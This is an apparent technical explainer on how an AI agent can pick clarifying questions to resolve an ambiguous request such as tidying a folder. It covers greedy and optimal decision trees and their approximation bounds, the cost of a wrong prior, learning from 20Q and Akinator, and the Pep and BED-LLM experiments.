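Real agents always face such a limit, which makes the best tree hard to find. Researchers have known since 1976 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time unless P = NP (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025, *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*). Unless P = NP, there is also no fast algorithm that can guarantee a tree within a factor smaller than ln m of the best, where m is the number of meanings and ln is the natural logarithm.

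When the list of possible meanings is short, an agent can compute the best tree of questions. It works out the best next question for every set of meanings that might remain, starting with the smallest sets. This is feasible for twelve meanings, which have only 4,096 subsets. With 50 meanings it generally isn't, and the agent needs a simpler method, such as a greedy policy.

To see how badly that can go, suppose that half the people who make some request want all their files sorted. Each of the others wants the files in one of ten subfolders renamed or deleted, and the two actions are equally likely. Subfolder 1 accounts for half of these cases, subfolder 2 for a quarter, and so on, with the last two equally likely. The agent can ask "Is it about subfolder 1?" and the same question about each of the other nine. It can also ask "Do you want files renamed?" and "Do you want files deleted?",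 but it has no question about sorting.

Asking about subfolder 1 and asking about renaming both have a 1/4 chance of a yes, so a greedy agent is indifferent between them. The tie recurs after each no. If the agent always picks the subfolder, a person who wants sorting has to say no ten times, and the average dialogue takes 6.5 questions. An agent that asks about renaming and then deleting knows after two noes that the person wants sorting, and it averages about 2.75 questions. A slight change in the probabilities would make the greedy agent strictly prefer the subfolder question at each tie. If the question "Do you want everything sorted?" is added, even the greedy agent averages 2.5 questions. When an agent writes its own questions, looking for a missing one may therefore help more than planning further ahead.

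Dasgupta proved in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004) that this gap has no upper limit. For any n, there are 2n + 1 meanings and a set of questions about them for which the best tree takes fewer than three questions on average and the greedy tree takes at least n/2. The greedy policy ignores how one question affects the usefulness of the next. The meanings may fall into clusters that are easy to search once the agent has found the right one, but the questions that find it look weak at first.

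### What greedy policies guarantee

Dasgupta's main result is more encouraging. The greedy rule is not always optimal, but its expected number of questions is at most 4 ln(1/p_min) times that of the best tree, where p_min is the probability of the least likely meaning. Many algorithms for active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label, already used this rule, and people often described it as optimal.

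The proof relies on a measure of progress with diminishing returns, meaning that a question never becomes more valuable as the dialogue goes on. Expected information gain can rise. In the folder example, it is 0.544 bits for "Is it C?" at the start, but 1 bit after the user has said no to A and B. Dasgupta instead uses the prior probability that a question is expected to rule out, which falls from 0.219 to 0.125 for the same question. The yes/no question with the most even split scores highest on both measures, as Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019) note in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, so the guarantee also covers an agent that maximises expected information gain.

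In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) developed a general theory of this kind of diminishing returns. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a step never grows as more observations come in. The theory guarantees that greedy choices do reasonably well in such problems, including asking questions, placing sensors, and choosing whom to send free samples.

Golovin and Krause first claimed a guarantee with a factor that grows with a single logarithm. Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, used an example with five equally likely cases and three tests to show that one step of the proof counted some cases twice. The revised guarantee squares the logarithm, giving a factor of (ln(1/p_min) + 1)² for yes/no questions.

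Even the squared bound fails for the general problem. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a counterexample with four items of unequal cost. The bound implies that the greedy policy is optimal in this case, but the greedy policy costs 1.15 times as much as the best policy. A computer search raised this ratio to 1.3. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) had already proved a bound with a single logarithm, though with a factor of 4 in front.

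An agent whose yes/no questions all take equal effort to answer can ignore most of this. Dasgupta's 4 ln(1/p_min) is never larger than (ln(1/p_min) + 1)², so the older result already implies the squared one. However, a single very unlikely meaning makes Dasgupta's bound large. Zhuo and Nagarajan removed this dependence with a slightly different greedy rule, which picks the question expected to rule out the most meanings per unit of effort. Their factor, 8(1 + ln m), depends only on the number of meanings, m, and holds even when some questions take more effort to answer than others.

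| Result | Greedy cost, as a multiple of the best | Folder | 1,000 equally likely meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta | 4 ln(1/p_min) | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| Golovin and Krause | (ln(1/p_min) + 1)² | 9.5 | 62.5 |
| Zhuo and Nagarajan | 8(1 + ln m) | 19.1 | 63.3 |

None of these numbers is useful for the folder, because the greedy policy is optimal there and even a careless agent needs at most three questions. The guarantees describe how the worst case grows as problems get large, and typical cases are usually much better.

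Zhuo and Nagarajan's rule ranks the folder questions differently, though. It counts the meanings ruled out rather than their probability, so it ranks "Should I delete anything?" and "Is it A?" equally, since each is expected to rule out two meanings. If the deletion question were any easier to answer, the agent would ask it first.

For n equally likely meanings, Li and colleagues found that the greedy policy does better relative to the best possible policy when the problem is harder. On average, the greedy policy asks at most 6 log n / log C times as many questions as the best policy, where C is the best policy's average number of questions. If C is about √n, the greedy policy asks at most 12 times as many questions, however large n is.

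The bounds in the table concern the average, but people may care more about avoiding a long dialogue. In the folder example, the descending list averages 1.75 questions but takes three a quarter of the time. Starting with the deletion question always takes two. If the person will answer only two questions, the agent should start with deletion, because the descending list may leave it guessing which files to delete. If annoyance grows with the square of the number of questions, the list is still slightly better (3.75 against 4 on average), but if it grows with the cube, starting with deletion is better (8 against 9.25). Al-Thani and colleagues showed that a single greedy policy comes within a bounded factor of the best for every such power, although the factor rises steeply with the power.

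### How few questions are enough

Huffman's tree may use any question that divides the meanings into two groups, and 20 meanings can be divided in 524,287 ways. Dagan and colleagues asked how small a fixed set of questions can be if it has to work for every possible prior. Roughly 1.25ⁿ questions are enough to do exactly as well as Huffman's tree on n meanings, and for infinitely many values of n about that many are necessary. Filmus and Mehalel (2021) later worked out the minimum size for all n in *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, and it still grows exponentially.

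If the agent accepts an average of up to the entropy plus one questions, a pool of 2n − 3 possible questions is enough for n meanings. The agent puts the meanings in some order and uses two types of question, "Is it X?" and "Does it come before X?" Under the policy of Dagan and colleagues, if the most likely remaining meaning has a probability of at least 0.3, the agent asks about it directly. Otherwise, it asks the "before" question that splits the ordered list into two parts as close as possible to equal probability.

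For four meanings, this makes five questions. If the meanings in the folder example are ordered from gentlest to most drastic (sort, rename, delete duplicates, delete old files), the stock consists of the four "Is it X?" questions and "Should I delete anything?", which splits the list in the middle. These are the agent's five candidates. With only four meanings, they are enough to build the best possible tree for any prior. That tree either takes the meanings one at a time or splits them two and two, and a two-and-two split always takes two questions, however the meanings are paired.

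The policy can also need fewer questions on average than always choosing the most even split. With weights of 15, 7, 6, 6 and 5, the most likely meaning has a probability of 0.38, so the agent asks about it first. If the answer is no, the most likely remaining meaning has a probability of 7/24, just under 0.3, so the agent splits the remaining meanings into 7 and 6 against 6 and 5. The average is 87/39 questions, the same as with Huffman's tree.

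An agent needs both types of question. "Is it X?" questions are slow when many meanings are about equally likely. "Before" questions are wasteful when the agent is almost certain of a meaning in the middle of the list, because confirming it takes two questions, one to rule out the earlier meanings and one to rule out the later ones.

Many requests combine several choices, such as what to do and which files to do it to. An agent can settle these one after another with the same two types of question. For r choices, the average number of questions is at most the entropy plus r. If 10,000 meanings consist of 100 actions applied to 100 groups of files, the agent needs about 400 possible questions to choose from, compared with about 20,000 for a single list. Settling the two choices separately adds at most one question on average.

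### The price of a wrong prior

So far the agent's prior has been correct. Suppose instead that people's wishes follow the probabilities p, but the agent believes q and builds the best tree for q. If every probability in q is a power of 1/2, a meaning x takes exactly log₂(1/q(x)) questions. The average over the people who actually turn up is then

Σ p(x) × log₂(1/q(x)) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy H(p) is what a perfectly informed agent would pay at best, and D(p‖q) is the price of being wrong. It is zero only when q equals p.

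| What the agent believes about A, B, C, D | Questions needed for each | Expected number | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 (correct) | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 (uniform) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 (reversed) | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 2.625 | 0.875 |

Being confidently wrong about what people want adds more questions than having no idea. On average, an agent with no idea asks a quarter of a question more than a well-informed agent, while an agent with the probabilities backwards asks 50 per cent more questions than the well-informed one.

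When q contains numbers that aren't powers of 1/2, the formula is no longer exact, because a branch can't have a fractional length. Dagan and colleagues give a version that always holds. It applies to any tree that separates all the meanings by yes/no questions, and it assigns probability 1/2ᵈ to a meaning that sits d questions deep. The average number of questions the tree needs is exactly H(p) plus the divergence of p from these probabilities. Every tree therefore implies a prior, even if nobody chose one. An agent that always asks about deletion and then asks one more question is treating the four meanings as equally likely.

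The effect of an error depends on whether the agent's estimate is too low or too high. For each factor of two by which the agent underestimates a meaning's probability, people who intend that meaning answer one more question. If the agent gives a meaning a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, because no number of questions will reach that meaning.

In practice, if the person wants something that isn't on the agent's list, the dialogue still ends, but with a wrong answer. Suppose they want the files compressed. They say no to sorting, renaming and deleting duplicates, so the agent concludes by elimination that it should delete the old files. It could avoid this by acting only after a yes. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) analyses this rule and shows that the best tree still averages fewer questions than the entropy plus one. Adding the confirmation to an existing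 tree lengthens the dialogue by at most half a question on average. For the folder, it adds an eighth of a question, since only the people who want old files deleted have to answer once more.

### Limiting the damage

Besides learning better probabilities from experience, an agent can depend less on them by averaging its prior with a uniform one. This never reduces a meaning's probability by more than half, so it adds at most about one question to any branch. It also gives each of the n listed meanings a probability of at least 1/(2n), so if the mixed probabilities set the branch lengths, no branch takes much more than log₂ n questions. For the agent with the reversed prior, the mixed probabilities are 3/16, 3/16, 1/4 and 3/8. The agent now expects to ask the same number of questions whether it opens with the deletion question or keeps its old list. If it opens with the deletion question,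 the average number it actually needs falls from 2.625 to 2.

*Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz, Lavastida and colleagues, 2024) studies a more careful method for options that have a natural order, such as how many days old a file must be before the person wants it deleted. Each question names an entry in a sorted list of n entries, and the person answers whether the target is that entry, an earlier one or a later one. Ordinary binary search ignores the prior and always asks about the middle entry, which takes about log₂ n questions. Halving the predicted probability each time takes at most about H(p) + 1 questions if the prediction is right, but can take a number proportional to n if it is wrong.

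The algorithm works in rounds, numbered from 0. Round i halves the predicted probability 2ⁱ times, then checks whether the target lies within 2^(2ⁱ) places of either end of the remaining range. If it does, ordinary binary search finds it. Otherwise the next round begins, with twice as many halvings and a much wider check. If the target is still missing after many halvings, the prediction must have put very little probability near it. Either the target is close to the edge of the range, where the check soon finds it, or the prediction was far off.

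The error η is the earth mover's distance between the predicted and true probabilities. If the predicted probabilities were piles of earth, η would be the amount that has to move, multiplied by how far, to turn them into the true ones. If the agent is sure of 30 days and the truth is 32, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite but η is only 2. Dinitz and colleagues proved that the expected number of questions is at most 4H(p) + 8 max(log₂ η + 2, 1) + 8, and that, apart from the constants, no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

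However, the bound's constants are large. It is never below 16 questions, which is enough for ordinary binary search to handle 65,000 entries. For the lists an agent is likely to face, the experiments are better evidence. On records of who answered questions on the help sites AskUbuntu and SuperUser, the algorithm saved 20 to 25 per cent of comparisons on average. On StackOverflow, it needed about 10 per cent more comparisons than simply trusting the prediction. Mixing the prediction with a uniform one helped only marginally on these data, but it made the search more robust in simulations.

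An agent should also keep its whole prior instead of reducing it to a best guess. Dinitz and colleagues give the example of a target that is equally likely to be a quarter or three quarters of the way along the list. One well-chosen question is almost enough to locate it, but a search that spreads outwards from any single point will start far from the target at least half the time.

In *Tree Search With Distributional Predictions*, Dinitz and Dong (2026) extended the method to options arranged in a branching structure, such as nested folders, where each answer gives the direction to go next. They also measured how many extra queries the caution requires when the prediction is perfect. On four large trees, their algorithm used 22 to 32 per cent more queries than one that relied entirely on the prediction. On a tree made from Luxembourg's road network, for example, it averaged 14.3 queries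 instead of 11.8.

Most of the meanings an agent has to choose between have no such structure. There is no distance between renaming files and deleting duplicates by which to measure the error, so these algorithms don't apply. For requests like the folder one, the agent has to rely on the cruder protections of mixing some uniform probability into its prior and waiting for a yes before acting.

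## Estimating the probabilities of what the person means

So far we have assumed the agent's prior of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A bad prior makes the dialogue longer, and leaving out a meaning can make it end in the wrong action, so the agent needs a sensible way to estimate these probabilities. It can count what earlier people wanted, use correlations between people's preferences, or ask a language model what the request might mean.

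### Counting what earlier people wanted

Suppose 4,000 people have asked an agent to tidy a folder, and 2,000 of them wanted sorting, 1,000 wanted renaming, and 500 wanted each kind of deletion. The prior is then 1/2 for sorting, 1/4 for renaming, and 1/8 for each kind of deletion.

With only a few records, the shares are unreliable. After four requests, two for sorting and two for renaming, both kinds of deletion would have a probability of zero. A common remedy is to add one imaginary request for each meaning before counting. The counts are then 3, 3, 1 and 1, which gives probabilities of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. After 4,000 real requests, the four imaginary ones make almost no difference.

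The records have to show what people wanted, which may differ from what the agent did. If an agent sorts every folder and counts everyone who doesn't complain as having wanted sorting, its records will soon suggest that nearly everybody wants it. Guessing games avoid this problem because the player knows the right answer and reveals it at the end.

### How 20Q learns from its players

20Q is a computer version of twenty questions that Robin Burgener wrote in 1988. Scienceline's *Twenty Questions, Ten Million Synapses* (2006) describes how it learned. When the program guessed wrong, the player typed in the right object, and the program stored the player's answers with it. By 2006, between 30,000 and 50,000 people a day were playing the online version, which knew about 10,000 objects. It guessed right 80 per cent of the time after 20 questions and 98 per cent after 25. If every question halved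 the possibilities, about 13 questions would identify one of 10,000 equally likely objects, so 20 leave some room for uneven splits and odd answers.

*Artificial neural network guessing method and game* (Burgener, 2006), a patent application, describes a program whose memory is a large table of objects and questions. Each cell contains a weight. Its sign shows whether players thinking of that object tend to answer yes or no, and its size shows how strongly. After a correct guess, the program adjusts the object's weights to reflect the answers it just received. A plain yes counts for 4 and a vaguer answer for less. In one example, a player thinking of a dog says yes to "Can it bite?", and the weight for that cell rises to 5,004.

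The program chooses each question using the objects that currently rank highest. For each possible question, it totals the weights that point to yes and the weights that point to no, then asks the question with the smallest difference between the totals. This is roughly the same as choosing the most even split. Occasionally, it instead asks the question that best separates the top object from its rivals, to check whether the top object is right.

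An answer moves objects up or down the ranking but never removes them for good. Scienceline describes a talk in which Burgener gave the example of a player who is thinking of a horse but starts by saying that it is a vegetable. By the sixth or seventh question, the other answers outweigh the first one, and the program asks something like "Does it have fur?"

The patent application doesn't mention a separate prior probability for each object. The table mostly records how people with a given object in mind answer each question, which an agent also needs to apply Bayes' rule. However, the weights grow with every game, so objects that players choose often tend to have larger weights than rare ones. This probably gives popular objects an advantage in the ranking, much as a prior would.

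Because 20Q learns from its players, it also learns their mistakes. Scienceline reports that it classifies dolphins as fish and rabbits as rodents, since most players do. These mistakes help it guess correctly because they match the answers players tend to give. Likewise, if many people who want duplicates removed from the folder say no to "Should I delete anything?", perhaps because they don't think of removing a spare copy as deleting, the agent should expect that answer from them.

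Players also disagree. Some would say you can eat a pig, while others would say no for religious reasons. Burgener proposes keeping separate weights for different groups of players and either asking people which group they belong to or guessing it from their answers. This leaves fewer records for estimating each group's weights.

### What Akinator's questions reveal

Akinator, which the French company Elokence launched in 2007, plays a similar game, mostly guessing real people and fictional characters. It also learns from past games, but Elokence doesn't publish its method. *A Mirror to Human Question Asking* (Sasson and Kenett, 2023) studied it using a program that played thousands of games and recorded 7,473 different questions.

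They also started 10,000 games just to see the opening question, 5,000 in November 2021 and 5,000 in December. In November, the opening question in about 75 per cent of games was whether the character made YouTube videos, in one of three wordings. In December, only 8 games opened with that question. About two thirds of the December games opened with a question about the character's gender, and a fifth with a question about whether the character and the player knew each other.

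Sasson and Kenett suggest that the openings changed because Akinator keeps learning from its games. If so, its estimates can shift a lot within a month. But Elokence could also have changed the program by hand, and the data fit both explanations.

Some of Akinator's most frequent questions were surprising, and general questions sometimes came after more specific ones. Sasson and Kenett suspect that Akinator chooses some questions to amuse or surprise the player rather than to gain information. This is another reason a system's questions are a poor guide to its prior.

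The collection also contained near-duplicates, such as "Is your character real?" and "Does your character really exist?" Players can suggest new questions, and the program doesn't seem to detect when two mean the same thing. This probably slows its learning, because the records for what is effectively one question are split between two entries.

### Inferring one preference from another

Counting works best for requests that many people have made and for preferences that the agent can ask about directly. An agent can learn more from each answer if it knows which preferences tend to occur together.

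Suppose the agent also needs to know whether the person wants a backup and whether they want a preview of the changes. Suppose too that half of all people are cautious, and that 90 per cent of them want a backup and 80 per cent want a preview. Of the other half, 20 per cent want a backup and 10 per cent want a preview. Before asking anything, the agent estimates a 45 per cent probability that the person wants a preview.

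The agent then asks "Should I keep a backup?" If the person says yes, the probability that they are cautious rises from 50 to 82 per cent, and the probability that they want a preview rises to 67 per cent. If they say no, these probabilities fall to 11 and 18 per cent. On average, the question about backups removes 0.19 bits of uncertainty about previews, which the agent hasn't asked about.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to adapt an assistant's replies to people it knows nothing about. In one example, a user asks what to do about a headache. A marathon runner with a race the next day may want ibuprofen, while a pregnant woman should avoid it but may not know to mention her pregnancy. A request like this can involve 20 to 30 possible preferences, which is too many to ask about, and any one person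 cares about only two to four of them.

The method, Pep, first learns from other people's complete preference profiles how one preference predicts another. It can do this by sorting people into types, like the cautious and less concerned people above, or by using a form of linear regression, as the experiments did. During the dialogue with a new user, it updates its estimate of the user by Bayes' rule after each answer. It asks either the question with the highest information gain or the one whose answer is most uncertain, depending on which worked better in trial runs on similar data. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including the preferences it never asked about, and a language model uses the profile to write the reply.

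Bose and colleagues tested Pep on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with simulated users who answered briefly and volunteered nothing. GPT-4.1 wrote the replies to these users and judged how well each reply suited its user. In the table, 0 is the score of a reply written without any knowledge of the user, and 100 is the score of a reply based on the full profile.

| Method | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense | Average |
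|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Pep | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Asking nothing and assuming that the user is like the average person (third row) did better overall than asking five questions from a model trained for the task. Pep's five questions added about five points to that score.

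Pep's choice of questions contributed only a small part of the gain. Its five questions closed 24 per cent of the gap between the population average and the full profile, while five random questions closed 21 per cent, so careful selection saved about one question. When Bose and colleagues removed the links between preferences, the score stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. Most of the benefit therefore came from using each answer to infer other preferences. Almost any question helps with that, which may be why the choice of questions mattered so little.

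The model trained by reinforcement learning had eight billion parameters, while Pep had about 10,000. Both learned from complete profiles, but the larger model received only one score at the end of each dialogue and had to infer from it which questions had helped. On the maths problems, it ended up asking every user the same questions in the same order. On average, it needed three to five times as many questions as Pep to reach the same score, according to the abstract, but the results for individual domains range from 2.5 times as many on maths to more than 15 times on social and common-sense problems.

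Adapting to the answers isn't enough, however. On the social problems, CollabLLM, a model trained to be a good conversation partner, changed its next question 75 per cent of the time when given a different answer, compared with 62 per cent for Pep. But it scored only 24.8 on those problems, because its follow-up questions were about general topics like the user's background.

An agent that tidies folders would need similar profiles of earlier users, and most developers probably don't have them. The benchmark also left out preferences that only three or fewer simulated users cared about, so the results provide little evidence about people with unusual wishes, for whom a population average is most likely to be wrong.

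### Asking a language model what the request could mean

There may be no records for a new kind of request. The agent can still use a language model to generate guesses about what the person might want, because the model's training data contain many descriptions of what people want.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) describes an early system, a shopping assistant tested on 150 tasks. In each task, the assistant was given a list of ten similar products, such as hair serums or phone cases, and treated each as equally likely to be the one the user wanted. GPT-4 played the user. It also wrote eight yes/no questions at a time and, for each product, scored each possible answer as 1 if it fit the product's description and 0 if it didn't. The assistant then asked the question that it expected to leave the least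 entropy over the products.

After three questions, this assistant was more likely to pick the right product than plain GPT-4 was after four. It also beat a version of GPT-4 that reasoned about what to ask before each question. By the fourth question, none of them had much left to learn.

The folder doesn't come with such a list. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write the list as well. In a game of guessing animals, the model named 20 animals that fitted the answers so far, then checked its list and replaced any that didn't fit. The longer the game went on, the more animals failed this check.

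Kobalczyk and colleagues also compared weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities with weighting them all equally. Equal weights led to clearly better questions. The test was small, with 15 target animals and ten questions per game, but the result supports their argument that the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers reflect its training and may have little to do with what a particular person has in mind.

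### BED-LLM, step by step

BED-LLM, the system of Choudhury and colleagues, follows the same general plan but treats the person's answers as uncertain. At each turn, it goes through six steps:

1. It asks the language model for a varied list of meanings, aiming for at least 15. For the folder, the model might suggest sorting, renaming, deleting duplicates, deleting old files and compressing large ones.
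2. It discards meanings that contradict earlier answers. For each meaning, the model estimates how likely a person who meant it would have been to give each of those answers. If any of these probabilities is below 0.2, the meaning goes. Meanings from the previous turn stay on the list if they also fit the latest answer. If the list is too short, the system repeats these two steps, up to three times.
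3. It gives all the remaining meanings the same probability.
4. It shows the list to the model and asks for 15 questions that would divide it roughly in half.
5. It estimates the expected information gain of each question. For every meaning on the list, it reads off the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. Averaging these over the meanings gives the overall chance of each answer, which is all that the second formula for the gain requires.
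6. It asks the question with the highest gain, records the answer and starts again. If only one meaning is left, it asks directly whether that is the right one.

The list can be fairly short. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined closely, ten sampled meanings put five candidate questions in the same order as 85 did.

### Why BED-LLM ignores the model's own probabilities

Choudhury and colleagues ask a language model for possible meanings but ignore the probabilities it assigns them, because it puts far too much probability on a few. In one test, they gave a model two answers about a famous person and asked it 200 separate times to name someone who fitted both. Most replies were one of a handful of names, with Vincent van Gogh prominent among them, although the prompt had told the model to avoid the most famous people. Asking for a whole list in one reply helps, because the names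 already given are then in the model's context.

The models also failed to take earlier answers into account. After an answer had established that the person was male, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Such mistakes became more common as the dialogue went on. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that this happens because good questions are about very different things, which makes their answers hard to combine, and because models don't learn what a particular user wants during training.

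A language model's probabilities are also inconsistent with each other. The probability of "van Gogh, yes" may depend on whether the model first names a person and then predicts whether that person is European, or first predicts the answer and then names a person who fits. The two formulas for expected information gain always agree when the probabilities are consistent, but here they can give different results, so the system has to choose one. BED-LLM relies on the model's probabilities for the answers, because the model handles a few possible answers better than an open-ended range of people or wishes.

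Equal weights have drawbacks too. If the agent gives each of the four meanings of the folder request a probability of 1/4, "Should I delete anything?" yields an expected 1 bit and "Is it A?" only 0.811 bits, so the agent asks about deletion first. With the original prior, it would have asked about sorting first.

The weights also depend on how finely the model divides the possibilities. Suppose it lists sorting by type, sorting by date and sorting by project as three meanings, alongside renaming and the two kinds of deletion. Sorting then has a total probability of 1/2. If the model lists sorting only once, that probability falls to 1/4, even though nothing about the person has changed.

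The tests may also make equal weights look better than they are. Choudhury and colleagues asked another model for a list of 100 target animals that was as varied as possible, so it includes the quokka, the dugong and the blue dragon sea slug. A questioner that gives more weight to common answers like dogs and cats will do badly on such a list, but it might do well with real people. People who ask an agent to tidy a folder probably also mostly want one of a few common things.

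### How well BED-LLM works

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM with six language models on three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and things. The questioner could ask up to 20 questions and knew the category but not the list of targets. In the main tests, a second copy of the same model answered in place of a person. The table gives the percentage of targets that GPT-4o identified with the full method and with parts of it removed or changed. With 100 targets in each set, the standard errors are up to five percentage points.

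| Version | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks a question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Model reasons before asking | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split of the filtered list | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Full method | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| Full method, but with the model's raw beliefs | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full method, but the model picks the question | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Full method, but with the other formula for the gain | 70 | 55 | 26 |

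Success on animals drops most, from 93 to 25 per cent, when the method uses the model's raw estimates without the step that discards contradictions. That is well below the 45 per cent that GPT-4o achieves when it simply asks a question. Carefully calculating how well each question divides the listed animals doesn't help if many of them are impossible.

Listing and filtering the meanings accounts for only part of the improvement. When GPT-4o had the same kind of list and questions but had to pick the most informative question itself, it did much worse than the calculation, scoring 70 per cent on animals and 50 per cent on celebrities.

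Using the other formula for the gain, which needs the model's probabilities for the meanings themselves, also reduced success in all three sets and was much slower. With Qwen2.5-72B, it took about 25 minutes per animal on average, compared with a minute and a half for the full method and 16 seconds for simply asking. Even a minute and a half is noticeable when added to the time the person spends answering. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) points out that methods like BED-LLM repeat this computation at every turn, and avoids doing so by training the language model in advance.

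A person's taste in films is harder to identify than an animal. Choudhury and colleagues had a language model turn the ratings of each of 200 real users of a film website into a paragraph about that user's tastes. Another model then answered questions as if it were the user. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option, and it recommended ten films after each answer. The model playing the user rated the films from 1 to 5.

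BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those of a model that simply asked questions, but the advantage was smaller than in the guessing games. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model, which is encouraging because real people also differ from the questioner. But no real people took part, and a model role-playing a short description of someone's tastes is probably more consistent than the person would be.

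### The cost of treating answers as certain

Piriyakulkij et al. and Kobalczyk et al. assume that what a person means determines their answer to every question. The best question is then always the one that divides the probability most evenly. This assumption is safe for some tasks, such as programming, where Kobalczyk et al. also applied their method. The agent asks what the finished program should do with a particular input, and it can run each candidate program on that input to see the result.

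For most questions, a person's answer is less predictable. Suppose the agent gives the four meanings of the folder request equal weights and considers two questions. The numbers are the probability of a yes from a person with each meaning:

| Question | Sort | Rename | Delete duplicates | Delete old files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I delete anything?" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Do you have trouble finding files?" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

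An agent that treats answers as certain rounds these numbers to 0 or 1. Both questions then appear to split the four meanings evenly and yield a full bit, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With the actual probabilities, the deletion question yields 0.71 bits and the question about finding files only 0.03, so the agent may waste a turn by asking the second.

Choudhury and colleagues measured this effect by having BED-LLM choose questions only by how uncertain the answer was, without subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the meaning were known. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 93 to 88 per cent on animals, from 86 to 64 on celebrities and from 64 to 49 on things. The average drop across all six models was about 9 points on animals, 20 on celebrities and 10 on things. The drop may be largest for celebrities because many questions about people, such as whether someone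 is an artist, have no clear answer even if you know who the person is. In the film test, the simplified version did no better than a model that just asked questions.

The second term uses the same answer probabilities as the first, so an agent that already has them can subtract it without extra calls to the language model and has little reason to leave it out. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may answer wrongly or say "I don't know". They treat this as random noise and ignore it for simplicity, but mention that an agent could penalise questions whose answers would be uncertain.

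### Results with newer models

All six models in the BED-LLM experiments date from 2024, and newer models reason better. Other results suggest that this difference matters. In the animal game of Kobalczyk and colleagues, calculating the gain helped GPT-4o-mini less than the older GPT-3.5. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026), models with stronger reasoning gained more information per question, especially early in the game. Larger models proposed better candidate questions, and smaller ones partly made up for this by considering more candidates.

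In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ask whether language models still need outside help to update their beliefs. They use a version of BED-LLM's guessing game and a second test, ProteinWorld, in which a model classifies invented proteins from the results of simulated experiments. Because they set all the probabilities in ProteinWorld, they can calculate the correct posterior and compare it with the model's.

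Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posterior in the simpler version of ProteinWorld and stayed consistent over ten or more results. When they could also write and run code, they came close to the correct posterior even where it has no exact formula. Filbry and colleagues conclude that procedures such as BED-LLM's filtering may no longer be necessary.

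This would remove one of the two reasons for distrusting a model's beliefs, its failure to take earlier answers into account, but not the other, its overconfidence before any answers have come in. In ProteinWorld, the researchers give the model its prior. An agent asked to "tidy my project folder" has to estimate its own, and if that prior is bad, even a perfect update will give a bad posterior.

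An agent can get around this by combining a language model with records. The model lists the possible meanings, including ones nobody has asked for before, and the agent gives each a count of one. Whenever a person confirms what they wanted, the agent adds one to that meaning's count. The prior starts with BED-LLM's equal weights and moves towards what people actually want. How fast it moves depends on how many people make the same request.

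## Estimating a prior over questions from yes answers

An agent can also use records of past dialogues to estimate a prior over questions. It needs this prior because it can't score every possible question. Twenty meanings can be divided into two groups in more than half a million ways, and each division has many possible wordings. Scoring is also slow when a language model supplies the probabilities. With 15 candidate questions and 15 meanings, Choudhury and colleagues' system needs 225 new estimates each turn of how a person would answer.

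To narrow the search, the agent draws a few questions from a prior over questions, scores only those, and asks the best one. The prior doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it gives good questions enough probability that the agent is likely to draw at least one.

### Adding up what the yeses taught

Suppose the agent has opened 400 dialogues about tidying folders, 80 with each of its five candidate questions. Each time, it recorded the answer and, if the answer was yes, how many bits of entropy the yes removed. It can turn these records into a prior in four steps:

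1. For each question, divide the number of yeses by the number of times the agent asked it.
2. Multiply the result by the average entropy that a yes removed.
3. Replace any negative product with zero.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1.

| Question | Yeses out of 80 | Average bits a yes removed | Product | Prior over questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
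| "Is it A?" | 40 | 1.75 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| "Is it B?" | 20 | 1.75 | 0.438 | 0.23 |
| "Is it C?" | 10 | 1.75 | 0.219 | 0.11 |
| "Is it D?" | 10 | 1.75 | 0.219 | 0.11 |
| "Should I delete anything?" | 20 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.10 |

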